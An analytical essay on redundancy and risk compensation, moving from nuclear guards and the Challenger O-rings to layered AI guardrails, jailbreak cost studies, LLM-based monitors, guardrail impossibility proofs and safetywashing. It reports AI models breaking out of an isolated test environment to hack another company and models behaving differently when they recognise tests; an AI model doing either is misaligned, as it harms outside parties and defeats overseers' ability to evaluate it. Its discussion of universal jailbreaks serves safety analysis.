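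Nobody had publicly available data on the actual curve, and Bunn suspected that it differs between facilities and cultures. The computer models that planners used did not explicitly include shirking, so they predictably showed that more guards were better. He proposed collecting data from mock attacks, in which both sides carry something like laser-tag weapons. The guards know when an exercise is happening, however, so it is likely to hide shirking. (Experiments on double checking come closer to measuring the effect.)

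Ghaffarzadegan attributes a more basic objection to another commentator, George Apostolakis. Guards may not be redundant at all, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. In that case, the formula is wrong even if no guard shirks. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) complains more broadly that Sagan's article overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy.

### When easing off is rational

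Sagan and Bunn both pick the amount of shirking by hand. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives it from the checkers' incentives. Each member of a team of $n$ watches for the same error, which is present with probability $p$. If everyone misses it, the system crashes and each member suffers a penalty $B$. A checker who misses the error with probability $m$ pays an effort cost $c(m)$, which rises as $m$ falls. If the others each miss it with probability $q$, she chooses $m$ to minimize

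$$p\,m\,q^{\,n-1}B + c(m).$$

In equilibrium everyone chooses the same miss rate, so $q = m$ and

$$-c'(m) = p\,m^{\,n-1}B.$$

The left side is the effort a checker saves by being slightly less careful, and the right side is the resulting increase in her expected penalty. Her attention is less likely to matter in a larger team, so each checker always becomes less careful as the team grows. Whether the whole team gets worse depends on how the effort required rises as a checker pays more attention.

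If each halving of the miss rate takes a checker the same amount of effort, then $c(m) = -k \ln m$, where $k$ scales the effort, and the equilibrium condition becomes $p\,m^n = k/B$. The left side is now the chance of a crash, and it doesn't depend on team size. For example, if an error is certainly present and $k/B$ is 1%, a lone checker misses it 1% of the time. Two checkers miss it 10% of the time each and three miss it 21.5% of the time each, so the team still misses 1%. The extra checkers only divide the same total effort among more people, so the offset is exactly 100%.

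A larger team is more reliable if each further halving of a person's chance of error takes more effort than the last, as it probably does for someone already concentrating hard. It is still less reliable than it would be if nobody had eased off. If each halving takes less effort than the last, adding people makes a crash more likely.

These checkers judge their colleagues accurately. The problem is the shared penalty, which each checker suffers only when everyone misses the error. If she were also penalized for errors that a colleague caught after her, the size of the team would no longer affect her decision.

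### The second O-ring

Overcompensation, unlike shirking, is usually the work of managers rather than guards. Most organizations are under pressure both to produce and to be safe, and Sagan argues that they may use a safety improvement to produce more, such as by generating more nuclear energy. He also cites research finding that child-resistant aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents left them outside the medicine cabinet.

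His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after two rubber O-rings, both stiffened by the cold, failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. The second ring was meant to seal the joint if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the cold might make the first ring slow to seal. Four senior Thiokol managers initially supported a postponement, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. Another official later said, "we had faith in the secondary".

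The accident has other explanations. The presidential commission that investigated it emphasized pressure to launch on time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed a culture in which people followed rules that let risky launches go ahead unless someone could prove they were extremely unsafe. Sagan replies that the managers did discuss the cold that night, as the rules required, and that Vaughan doesn't explain why they didn't wait for the warmer weather forecast for the afternoon. He thinks they didn't wait because they trusted the backup.

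The managers' change of mind is good evidence that the second ring affected this decision. It doesn't show that the ring made the shuttle more dangerous overall, because the ring may have saved other flights. The managers also misjudged the engineering. If they had realized that cold could disable both rings, the reminder should not have reassured them. Accurate information would have helped at NASA, but Trammell's AI lab takes more risk even when it understands its safeguards perfectly.

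### Simulating the guards

Ghaffarzadegan published a computer simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms in 2008, and it supported two of them. Shared failures made security fall as managers hired more guards. Shirking wasted guards and made the shared failures worse. The third mechanism, overcompensation, did not backfire in the simulation.

In the conference version, the sites need the equivalent of ten fully effective guards but start with eight. Managers hire until they think security is adequate, but their perception lags by about six months. Guards start shirking once there are more than ten. Their effectiveness falls to 70% with twelve guards, 60% with fifteen and 55% with twenty or more.

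Guards' efforts add up in this model, so twelve of them do the work of 8.4, fifteen do the work of 9 and twenty do the work of 11. Managers who hire slightly too many guards therefore lose security, and they need about seventeen to regain the security they had with ten. Ghaffarzadegan calls this inefficiency rather than backfire, because security does recover. But the recovery depends on his assumption that effectiveness never falls below 55%, which guarantees that managers who can afford to keep hiring will eventually restore security. Sagan assumed that effectiveness could reach zero, and the simulation doesn't establish which assumption is right for real guards.

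In Ghaffarzadegan's model of overcompensation, managers who feel secure open new facilities and run the old ones harder. They then have to hire more guards, and security ends up roughly where it started. When Ghaffarzadegan added infiltrators, overcompensation at first made security fall less, because managers cut back once they noticed trouble. But over a longer period, the sites expanded until managers could no longer supervise all the guards, infiltrators got in, and security fell. Starting with weaker terrorists delayed this fall but did not prevent it.

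The finding of no backfire is less reassuring than it sounds, because the simulation measures guard strength relative to what the facilities need. A country with twice as many facilities therefore scores the same as before, even though it has twice as many targets. Unlike the Challenger managers, the simulated managers also perceive security accurately, though with a delay. Ghaffarzadegan proposed expanding supervision along with the guard force, which returned security to its target in the simulation.

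### Two pilots and a propped-open door

*Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004), another comment on Sagan, describes two F-15 pilots who shot down helicopters from their own side. Procedure required the pilots to confirm the helicopters' identity independently. The second pilot couldn't get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters, and each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. The check failed because the first pilot took this true report as confirmation of the helicopters' identity, which could have happened without either pilot being lazy.

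Carroll distinguishes the logic of the people who design a system from the logic of those who operate it. The pilots' procedure was designed to have two independent checks, but in operation it had less than one. According to Ghaffarzadegan's summary, Carroll thinks the most important effect of redundancy is that it makes us feel safe.

In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the design researcher Donald Norman (2004) adds a fourth reason to Sagan's three and calls it the dedicated worker problem. If security gets in the way of the work, the most conscientious employees will defeat it, for example by propping open locked doors with wastebaskets or writing down passwords that are too hard to remember. They do this because their deadlines are certain, while an attack is only possible. Norman doubts that training would solve the problem, since security professionals do the same, and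 he wants designers to take people's psychology into account from the start.

Each additional layer gives the dedicated worker another obstacle to remove, whether or not she trusts the other safeguards or knows about them. The problem can therefore grow with the number of layers even if nobody shirks.

Norman's example of shirking is weaker. More than 100 people had reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. He suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to notice. He may be right, but the reviewers may also have missed the error because they all relied on the same documents or never saw the switches themselves.

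### Filters and the people behind them

An output filter on an AI model is more like Sagan's pumps and engines than his guards. But people choose its training examples, decide how readily it flags outputs and read its alerts, and those people know about the other layers. Bunn notes that Sagan's problem can arise wherever an organization decides how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

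Suppose two filters each miss 5% of dangerous requests and fail independently, so that 0.25% get past both. Customers complain about blocked homework questions, and each filter's team responds by loosening its own filter until it misses 10%. Each team assumes that the other filter still misses 5%, so it expects 0.5% of dangerous requests to get past both, but the true figure is 1%. Both teams made a reasonable trade-off using an outdated number, and testing the filters together after every change would fix this.

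That kind of test is much easier to run on software than on guards. Engineers can send the same thousand attacks through each layer separately and see which layer has deteriorated. A popular chatbot also receives attempted misuse constantly, whereas most nuclear guards never meet an attacker. This should make shirking easier to detect among filter engineers, at least for common kinds of misuse. For rare and catastrophic misuse, developers depend on staged attacks, much as Bunn's nuclear sites do. They have to decide how skilled the mock attackers should be, because a filter that stops 99% of amateurs may stop very few experts.

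The people who review a model before its release are more like Sagan's guards. If internal testers, an outside evaluator and a safety committee all examine the same model, each knows that the others are looking. Carroll's pilots suggest how this could go wrong without anyone slacking. The outside evaluator might report finding no serious problems in two days with an early version, and the committee might read that as approval of the final one. (Companies can make the same mistake about each other, when a model's provider and its deployer each count on the other's checks.)

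Engineers are less likely to shirk when the layers do different jobs. An engineer working on the second of two nearly identical filters can easily assume that the first will catch whatever hers misses, but one whose monitor looks for suspicious patterns across a user's whole history can't expect refusal training to find them. Layers with different jobs are also less likely to share a weakness, though fewer of them may be able to stop any particular attack.

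Some newer monitors are language models that follow written instructions, so they might respond to being told about other checks, as a human guard might. For example, a developer could tell such a monitor that a human will review everything it passes. Running the same cases with and without that sentence would show whether it raises the monitor's miss rate.

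## The view that AI guardrails reassure more than they protect

Guardrails are the filters and refusals that developers use to stop a model from giving harmful answers. Critics have applied to them Schneier's complaint about security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. People may expect more of a guardrail than it can do, even if nobody relying on it has become careless.

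Burt, Maietta and Posniewski warn company lawyers in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that a firm whose only safety strategy is guardrails may be "managing appearances". A chatbot can give wrong but plausible medical advice, or discriminate against a protected group, without using any word that a filter looks for. All three work for a vendor, Luminos.AI, and they mostly have word filters in mind, which are much simpler than the layers of safeguards around a leading model.

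This criticism combines two claims, that guardrails stop little harm and that people believe they stop more than they do. Each claim needs its own evidence, because people can recognize that a weak filter is weak, and they can overestimate even an excellent one.

### A proof that guardrails can fail

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. His argument, published in a journal in May 2026, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

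Vassilev starts with a policy that forbids infinitely many prompts. Most policies do, because a forbidden request usually stays forbidden no matter how much small talk surrounds it. He then picks a number $n$ and considers the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits", where $x$ is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of all but finitely many forbidden prompts.

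If a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some $x$, someone could write a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and then outputs that $x$. The program would be short, because only the number $n$ in it changes, and writing $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. For example, if the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits and $n$ is a million, the whole program takes about 10,020 bits. Yet it would output a prompt that, according to the proof, no program under a million bits can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

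Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the theorem alone doesn't establish this. The unprovable statement is about how short a program could produce the prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without that information. A policy that forbids every prompt containing a certain word forbids infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, yet a simple text search blocks them all. The proof even relies on a program that picks out the forbidden prompts, as a perfect filter would.

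Vassilev's conclusion depends on both the theorem and his other argument, that finite rules can't keep up with the ambiguity of human language. That argument is plausible for policies about meaning or intent, and he gives many examples, but he doesn't prove it.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, identify more exactly which policies a filter cannot enforce perfectly. They consider filters on a model's output and assume that the model could produce any text. A filter that blocks everything forbidden and nothing else then exists only if some algorithm can decide, for every possible text, whether the policy forbids it. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases, but not for a policy against programs that do something harmful when run. A program might perform a long calculation and do harm only if the calculation ends, and Turing showed that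 no algorithm can always tell whether a calculation will end. Any filter that blocks all the harmful programs must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones.

A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still be wrong about only a tiny share of the texts it checks. Amer and colleagues note that a finite set of texts covers nearly all ordinary use. A filter that passed only the permitted texts in that set would never let through a forbidden text and would rarely block a permitted one in practice. Nobody has a general method for building such filters, but the theorem doesn't rule them out. The theorem doesn't apply to models with a maximum output length, for which a perfect filter exists in principle. Vassilev also considers systems that limit prompt length, and his most persuasive point about them is that nobody has the resources to test every prompt that would fit.

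But a low average error doesn't protect against someone who is looking for the errors. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of uses come from attackers, each of whom gets a forbidden output with probability $\sigma$ and then causes a loss of at least $\lambda$. The expected loss per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, no matter how well the filter works for everyone else. If one use in a million is an attack, one attack in ten succeeds and each success costs $50 million, a service with a billion uses a year should expect $5 billion in annual losses. The theorem doesn't provide $\alpha$, $\sigma$ or $\lambda$, so someone has to measure them.

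Some safeguards avoid the problem by judging actions instead of text. Software that watches an AI agent can stop it just before it takes a specified harmful action, such as deleting a database, without working out in advance what the agent's code will do. Amer and colleagues prove that this kind of monitor can be perfect, provided that it sees every action and can stop each one. (It can't judge whether a file that the agent writes will do harm later, on someone else's computer.)

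Vassilev himself doesn't think guardrails are useless. His proof gives attackers no method for bypassing them. In NIST's June 2026 announcement, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, he says the goal is that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommends that developers search constantly for new bypasses, update their guardrails to block them, and prepare to limit the damage when one succeeds.

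### What a bypass costs

Experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attack the safeguards of leading models. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak, a bypass that works across a range of forbidden requests, for every system they tested. The answers they obtained were about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

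The effort needed to bypass safeguards had risen steeply, though. AISI compared two systems released six months apart, after several companies had added layers of safeguards against biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to bypass the first system's safeguards, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new bypass. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

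Those hours are hard to translate into the time an outside attacker would need. When AISI tested safeguards for OpenAI, the company gave its testers unreleased prototypes and let them read the reasoning of its internal monitors. It also switched off some safeguards and account enforcement so they could examine parts of the system separately. An ordinary attacker has none of this help and may lose the account halfway through. But expert hours may not remain a good measure of the effort an attack takes, because AISI announced in February 2026 that it could find universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems automatically.

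The strength of safeguards also varies widely between companies. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a July press release from an AI security nonprofit, reports results for four leading models. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model. It counted a bypass as universal if it worked on over three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or hacking. Finding a universal bypass cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI had spent $14,200 without finding any for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

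The last two models may still be insecure. FAR.AI used only documented techniques, whereas AISI's experts needed a new one for the better of their two systems. FAR.AI describes its test as a minimum standard, so the failures are more informative than the passes. The other two companies could have prevented those failures with defenses that their competitors already use.

AISI found similar gaps within single models. Safeguards against biological misuse were often much stronger than those against other dangers, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any bypass. A developer that quotes only its best result can therefore mislead readers even if the figure is accurate.

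The price of a bypass is also a poor guide to how much damage it allows. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for bypasses that help with hacking. The scale awards points for how much a bypass adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and to use. A bypass that yields only what criminals can already buy elsewhere scores zero for added capability. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

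### Deterring amateurs and buying time

Defenders of guardrails reply that an imperfect filter still stops casual misuse. How much harm that prevents depends on who would have caused it. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, of whom 900 give up within ten minutes, another 90 give up within a day, and 10 never do. A guardrail that takes seven hours to bypass stops at least the first 900. It prevents at least 90% of the harm if everyone would have done equal harm, but at most 5% if the ten most persistent people would have done 95% of it.

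Fraud is probably closer to the first case and biological weapons to the second. That is awkward for the defenders, because the safeguards against biological misuse are among the strongest. But persistent attackers aren't necessarily skilled. A trained biologist with bad intentions may need little help from a chatbot, while an amateur who needs a lot of help may also be bad at bypassing safeguards.

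One skilled person can undo this advantage by publishing a bypass that amateurs can reuse. The difficulty of finding the bypass then no longer protects anyone, and protection depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes the weakness. Attackers can also turn to a less protected model, as FAR.AI warns. If that model is equally capable, a strong guardrail at one company mostly moves the misuse to another.

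Safeguards that only delay misuse can still be valuable. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know about or anticipate a dangerous capability and when malicious actors can readily use it. During that time, software companies can fix vulnerabilities and governments can prepare.

The buffer ends when someone releases an equally capable model whose safeguards users can remove. This is a particular problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users can cheaply strip out their refusal training, and the developer can't repair copies that are already on other people's computers. In July 2026, AISI found that the hacking abilities of two recent open-weight models matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Guardrails on a new closed model may therefore buy only about that much time against hacking. (Developers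 can try to leave dangerous material out of the training data instead. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October and found it effective, but not necessarily durable against further training.)

Guardrails can also delay misuse on a much shorter scale, because someone who spends hours attacking a filter gives the company hours to notice and close the account. This could matter a great deal for chemical and biological misuse, because safeguards in those fields weaken under sustained pressure. That finding comes from a tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in 2026, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI makes the related point that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, so a developer can put obstacles at several of them.

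The first claim is too strong to apply to all guardrails. It is fair to call a guardrail weak if someone can defeat it for $58, but one that delays experts for seven hours may prevent a lot of harm, especially if the company watches for attempts to break it.

### What people believe about guardrails

None of these tests addresses the second claim, that guardrails cause false confidence. To test it, researchers would have to ask people how much protection they expect from a guardrail and compare the answers with how well it works. They would also need to know what people believed beforehand.

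Suppose a filter cuts a chatbot's harmful answers from 20 to 10 in every 1,000 conversations, and the developer advertises the filter with a safety label. The table shows four ways users' estimates of the number of harmful answers might change.

| Estimate without the filter and label | Estimate with them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | Users were right and still are |
| 20 | 2 | The label has made users overconfident |
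| 60 | 10 | Users were too frightened and are now right |
| 3 | 2 | Users are overconfident, but mostly were before |

In the third row, people's sense of danger falls by 50 while the real danger falls by only 10. The label therefore fits the definition of safety theater, but it does good, like the ankle tags in Schneier's hospital. Users end up with the same false belief in the second and fourth rows, but the label accounts for much of it only in the second. A survey taken after the launch couldn't distinguish these two cases. An experiment that showed the label to a random half of users could, and it could also record whether those users checked the chatbot's answers less often.

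Burt and colleagues say that people who discuss guardrails often misunderstand what they can do, but they offer no measurements of this. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) gives a more precise warning. It discusses a way for developers to prove that their AI agent ran a particular guardrail. An agent with a valid proof can still be harmful, because guardrails make mistakes and a dishonest developer can look for weaknesses in one whose code is public. For example, a financial news agent could display its proof while giving false advice, which would mislead users who took the proof as a guarantee of good advice. The warning is about what the proof means, and it doesn't show how many users would make that mistake.

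Teenagers' safety, which state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about in 2025, is a practical example. A parent who turns on a chatbot's parental controls might stop asking what the child uses it for. If the controls prevent half of the harmful conversations and the parent's questions would have prevented more than half, the child is worse off with the controls. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model applies limits for users under 18 more consistently. If so, the controls now prevent more harmful conversations, but the net effect still depends on how much parents relax their supervision, which tests of the model can't measure.

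Developers could reduce the risk of false confidence by describing their guardrails more precisely. Amer and colleagues want anyone who offers an assurance to say which rules and circumstances it covers, and to distinguish proven guarantees from measured reliability and untested expectations. OpenAI makes a comparative claim of measured reliability when it calls Astra "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own tests and outside ones. Readers cannot work out from that comparison alone how often Astra's safeguards fail.

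### When capability passes for safety

Test scores can also create false confidence, including among researchers. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of passing off improvements in a model's general capability as progress in safety. This is easy when more capable models automatically score higher on a safety test. A company could train a larger model, see the score rise and announce that its safety work was succeeding.

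To see which tests had this problem, Ren and colleagues gave each model a capability score based on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put the results on a common scale and found the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. For the 26 chat models in the study, this score accounted for 71% of the variation across those tests. The researchers then checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on each safety test.

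The correlation with capability was 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, two common tests of alignment with human preferences. In MT-Bench a language model grades the answers to 80 conversations, and in Chatbot Arena users vote for the better of two answers. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the two alignment tests were roughly as good at measuring capability as the capability tests were.

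The improvement can still be real when the correlation is high. More capable models may well cause fewer accidents, but Ren and colleagues point out that these models can also do more harm when people misuse them. The score alone also doesn't show that safety work achieved anything beyond ordinary progress.

Resistance to attack seems much less open to safetywashing. In its 2025 report, AISI compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. That is a correlation of roughly 31%, and Ren and colleagues treat anything under 40% as low, though their calculation isn't identical to AISI's. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defenses. A developer therefore can't expect a better score just from training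 a larger model.

Another weakness of safety scores is that most public figures come from the developers themselves, a problem that independent testing addresses. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings. It developed a set of new tests with Nvidia, yet an Nvidia model came last in its tracker on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. Attackers compromised that model within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which did best.

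Even an independent score can mislead people who don't know what it measures. Argon's result measures how well the model resists prompt injection, in which outsiders try to turn it against its user. Google could truthfully advertise that result, and a customer might take it to mean that the model is also hard to misuse. FAR.AI tested whether users could get a model to help them harm others, and an earlier Google model failed that test to an attack that cost $278.

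## The view that layering is worth it despite changes in behavior

Defenders of layered safeguards claim that people are better off with the layers than without them. They can hold this view while conceding that filters fail, engineers become less careful, and developers release models they would otherwise have held back.

### No single safeguard is good enough

Dung and Mai point out that OpenAI lists defense in depth among its core safety principles, and several other developers' safety policies also refer to it. Developers have little choice, because no safeguard is good enough to use alone. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that attackers who can keep trying get through about half of protections. Dung and Mai worry that AI safety techniques share weaknesses but still prefer several techniques to one.

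Shared weaknesses limit what an extra layer can add, but they don't make it harmful. An attack succeeds only if every layer misses it, so the layers together can't miss more than the best of them misses alone:

$$P(\text{all miss}) \le \min_i m_i.$$

Suppose a filter misses 10% of dangerous requests and a monitor misses 30%. If their failures are independent, the pair misses 3%. If the monitor misses everything that the filter misses, the pair misses 10%, and the monitor adds nothing. The pair can do worse than the filter alone only if one layer interferes with the other, as the burning engine does in Sagan's example, or if people change their behavior.

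Some layers are outside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares defense in depth to fighting an infectious disease with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, and its AI examples include controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack. A supplier who vets buyers can stop an attacker no matter which model the attacker used. Such controls partly answer the complaint that strong guardrails at one company only push misuse to another. According to the report, layers are likely to help mostly with accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and less with systemic risks.

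A critic can reply that releasing a model with three layers should be compared with withholding the model, not only with releasing it with one layer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* criticizes policies that try to stop powerful AI from spreading, because they depend on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defenses across society. But that is only a reason not to rely on restriction alone, and a developer can both add layers and delay a release.

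### How much offset a critic has to show

If increased risk-taking offsets 60% of the expected safety gain, 40% remains. To show that layering isn't worth it, a critic has to show an offset near or above 100%, as in Trammell's model of a cautious lab, and not just that people take more risk.

The critic's task is somewhat easier than this, partly because safeguards cost money. A layer that costs $2 million and should prevent $10 million of harm stops being worthwhile once changes in behavior offset 80% of that benefit.

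The last layer can also do harm even if layering as a whole does good. In Sagan's example, three guards do better than one but slightly worse than two. (Under the assumptions Bunn preferred, that point comes much later.)

Finally, the offset can differ between harms. A developer's new filters might reduce fraud with an offset of only 30%, but also lead it to release a model that can help with biological weapons and that it would otherwise have withheld. The filters would then have increased the biological danger. Because fraud is common and easy to count, the developer's statistics would still show an improvement. A low offset for common harms is therefore only weak evidence of a low offset for catastrophes.

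### Why more flying can be good news

The defenders' third argument is that safety is partly meant to allow wider use. People fly because aircraft became safe, and it would be strange to treat the increase in flying as a failure of the engineering.

Suppose each passenger on a flight would pay $500 to avoid the risk of a crash, and only 1,000 people think the trip is worth at least that much after paying the fare. Engineers then reduce the risk to one that passengers would pay $50 to avoid, and another 19,000 people start to fly. These new passengers value the trip at amounts spread evenly between $50 and $500. The total cost of crashes rises from $500,000 to $1 million. With the original passengers alone, it would have fallen to $50,000, so the new passengers offset 211% of the expected $450,000 reduction.

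Yet every passenger expects to gain. The original passengers are each $450 better off and the new ones are $225 better off on average, for a total of about $4.7 million. The offset doesn't include these gains because it measures only harm.

In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, apply similar reasoning to AI. They write that cars became broadly beneficial only because societies surrounded them with seat belts, traffic laws, drivers' licenses, crash testing and better roads. They say the aim was "to make a powerful technology resilient enough for widespread use", not to stop people driving. They mean protections throughout society, not only the filters around a model.

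The welfare argument works for the passengers because they bear the risk themselves and judge it correctly. The table shows what happens if either condition fails.

| Case | Passengers' gain | Added harm to people on the ground | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers bear the risk and judge it correctly | $4.7 million | none | $4.7 million |
| Passengers overrate the improvement | −$0.3 million | none | −$0.3 million |
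| Flights also endanger people on the ground | $4.7 million | $10 million | −$5.3 million |

In the second row, the engineers cut the risk only to $300, but everyone believes it is $50. Many of the new passengers take trips that aren't worth the danger, and their losses outweigh everyone else's gains. In the third row, each passenger's trip also imposes expected harm on people on the ground, which the engineers cut from $10,000 to $1,000. But there are twenty times as many trips, so the total losses of people on the ground double from $10 million to $20 million.

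### Drivers and developers

A driver who uses better brakes to get home sooner comes fairly close to the first row, because he gets the extra time and is in the car if it crashes. He also endangers pedestrians, which is one reason the law limits his speed. Altman and Pachocki's own list includes traffic laws and licenses, so their comparison supports both wide use and outside limits on AI developers. They accept something like this, since they want an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown of the most advanced AI development when safety needs time to catch up.

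Some uses of AI are also close to the first row. A company that drafts contracts with a chatbot is harmed by the chatbot's mistakes and can have a lawyer check a sample of its work. If the developer makes the chatbot more reliable and the company uses it more, that is probably a benefit, even if the total number of mistakes rises.

The argument is much weaker for misuse and for AI agents that escape control, because the victims may never have used the model. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and says it is strengthening its safeguards. Hugging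 Face hadn't accepted the risk of that test in exchange for some benefit, as a passenger does when boarding a flight.

The developer may also overrate its safeguards, which puts it in the second row as well as the third. A driver who misjudges his brakes mostly hurts himself and may correct the mistake after a fright, but a developer's mistakes can hurt many people before the developer learns of them.

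Earlier technologies went through a period when outsiders bore much of the risk. Electricity killed workers and bystanders in cities across the United States before it had insulated wires, breakers, electrical codes and independent testing. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay for the OpenAI Foundation, credits those protections with making electricity both safer and more accessible. Imbue's *Common good* adds that seat belts entered US federal standards only in the 1960s, and that carmakers had long insisted that governments bore the greater burden of making driving safer. People used both technologies for decades before they had all their layers of protection. Zaremba thinks AI is moving too fast for such a delay and wants society to build the protections alongside it.

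### Matching use to the safety achieved

Carlsmith remarks that people would not fly unreliable planes. Developers might likewise use a system only as far as they have made it safe, and expand its use as its safeguards improve. This is still risk compensation, but a developer that accurately matched the system's use to its safety would never take on an unacceptable risk.

In the model Carlsmith (2025) presents in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, a developer has to keep its most powerful system within its safety range, the limit of what it can build and deploy safely. Safety research extends the range, but the developer also has to know where the range ends and be able to stop there. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that give off poison gas when touched. A heat lamp can melt the slime safely, but the explorers also need a flashlight to see it and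 the restraint to wait until it has melted.

Extending the safe range of capability doesn't make up for a poor estimate of where it ends. If a developer's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and it builds right up to that estimate, it will go too far half the time, no matter how far safety research has extended the range. If its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points on some scale of capability, it has to stop about 16 points short of its estimate to reduce the chance of going too far to 5%. Halving the errors would halve that margin.

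AI developers have a harder time estimating this than airlines do, because everyone can see a plane crash, while a model may behave well in testing and fail later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognize some tests and behave differently in them, and that a search that finds no risk doesn't show that the risk is low. Carlsmith himself worries more about dangerous systems that have proved useful and well behaved in tests than about obviously unreliable ones, which few people would want to use.

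Competition also makes restraint harder, though not necessarily impossible. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligent AI. The chance of human extinction is 50% if only your country rushes, 60% if only the other does, and 10% if neither does. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too. But if it expects restraint, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, and winning may not be worth that. Each country's restraint then gives the other a reason to hold back. This depends on both believing the risk is real, since a country that doesn't may rush whatever its rival does.

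### Owners, tests and release rules

Defenders can also try to prevent the behavioral side effects. To counter shirking and diffused responsibility, for example, they can give each layer a named owner. Companies in many industries keep risk registers, which list each risk with its owner and a plan for reducing it. If a company holds an engineer responsible for every attack her filter misses, including those that another layer catches, she has the incentive that Cheng's checkers lacked.

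She also needs the power to act on what she finds. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safeguards for AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, argues that safeguards need to be explicitly connected. For example, an alarm has to reach something with the authority to intervene in time. The survey also recommends that layers draw on partly independent observations, models and authority. Three owners are less independent than they seem if they all need the same manager's permission to stop a release.

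Testing each layer separately can reveal neglect that a test of the whole system would miss. Suppose two layers together miss 1% of attacks. Each might miss 10% and fail independently of the other, or one might miss 1% while the other has stopped working. Engineers can find out which is true by switching off one layer at a time. They also have to keep the attacks comparable, because results vary with the attackers' instructions, tools and number of attempts.

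The third remedy is to set release rules in advance. Several developers have made if-then commitments, which tie required safeguards to capability thresholds. These commitments can limit risk compensation, but a rule that only requires particular safeguards doesn't cap the remaining risk. A rule that limits marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies, doesn't cap total risk either. If the rule allows each release to raise total risk by 10%, ten releases can raise it to 2.6 times its original level.

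A developer can also rewrite its own rules. Carlsmith wants the law to bar companies from proceeding with AI development that could kill everyone until a neutral third party certifies that the work meets clear safety standards. He would require a safety case (a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe) at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. As he says, this is vastly more than AI companies currently have to do.

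There is little evidence that any of these remedies works for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk registers, assigned responsibilities and if-then commitments, but its tables include no measurements of the harm these prevent. Zaremba's history of electricity suggests that independent testing and fixed standards can help, but the technology was also improving, so it is hard to know how much they contributed. Ghaffarzadegan found that expanding supervision along with the guard force restored security, but this was in a mathematical simulation, not a test with real guards.

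## How much of a safety gain do people give back?

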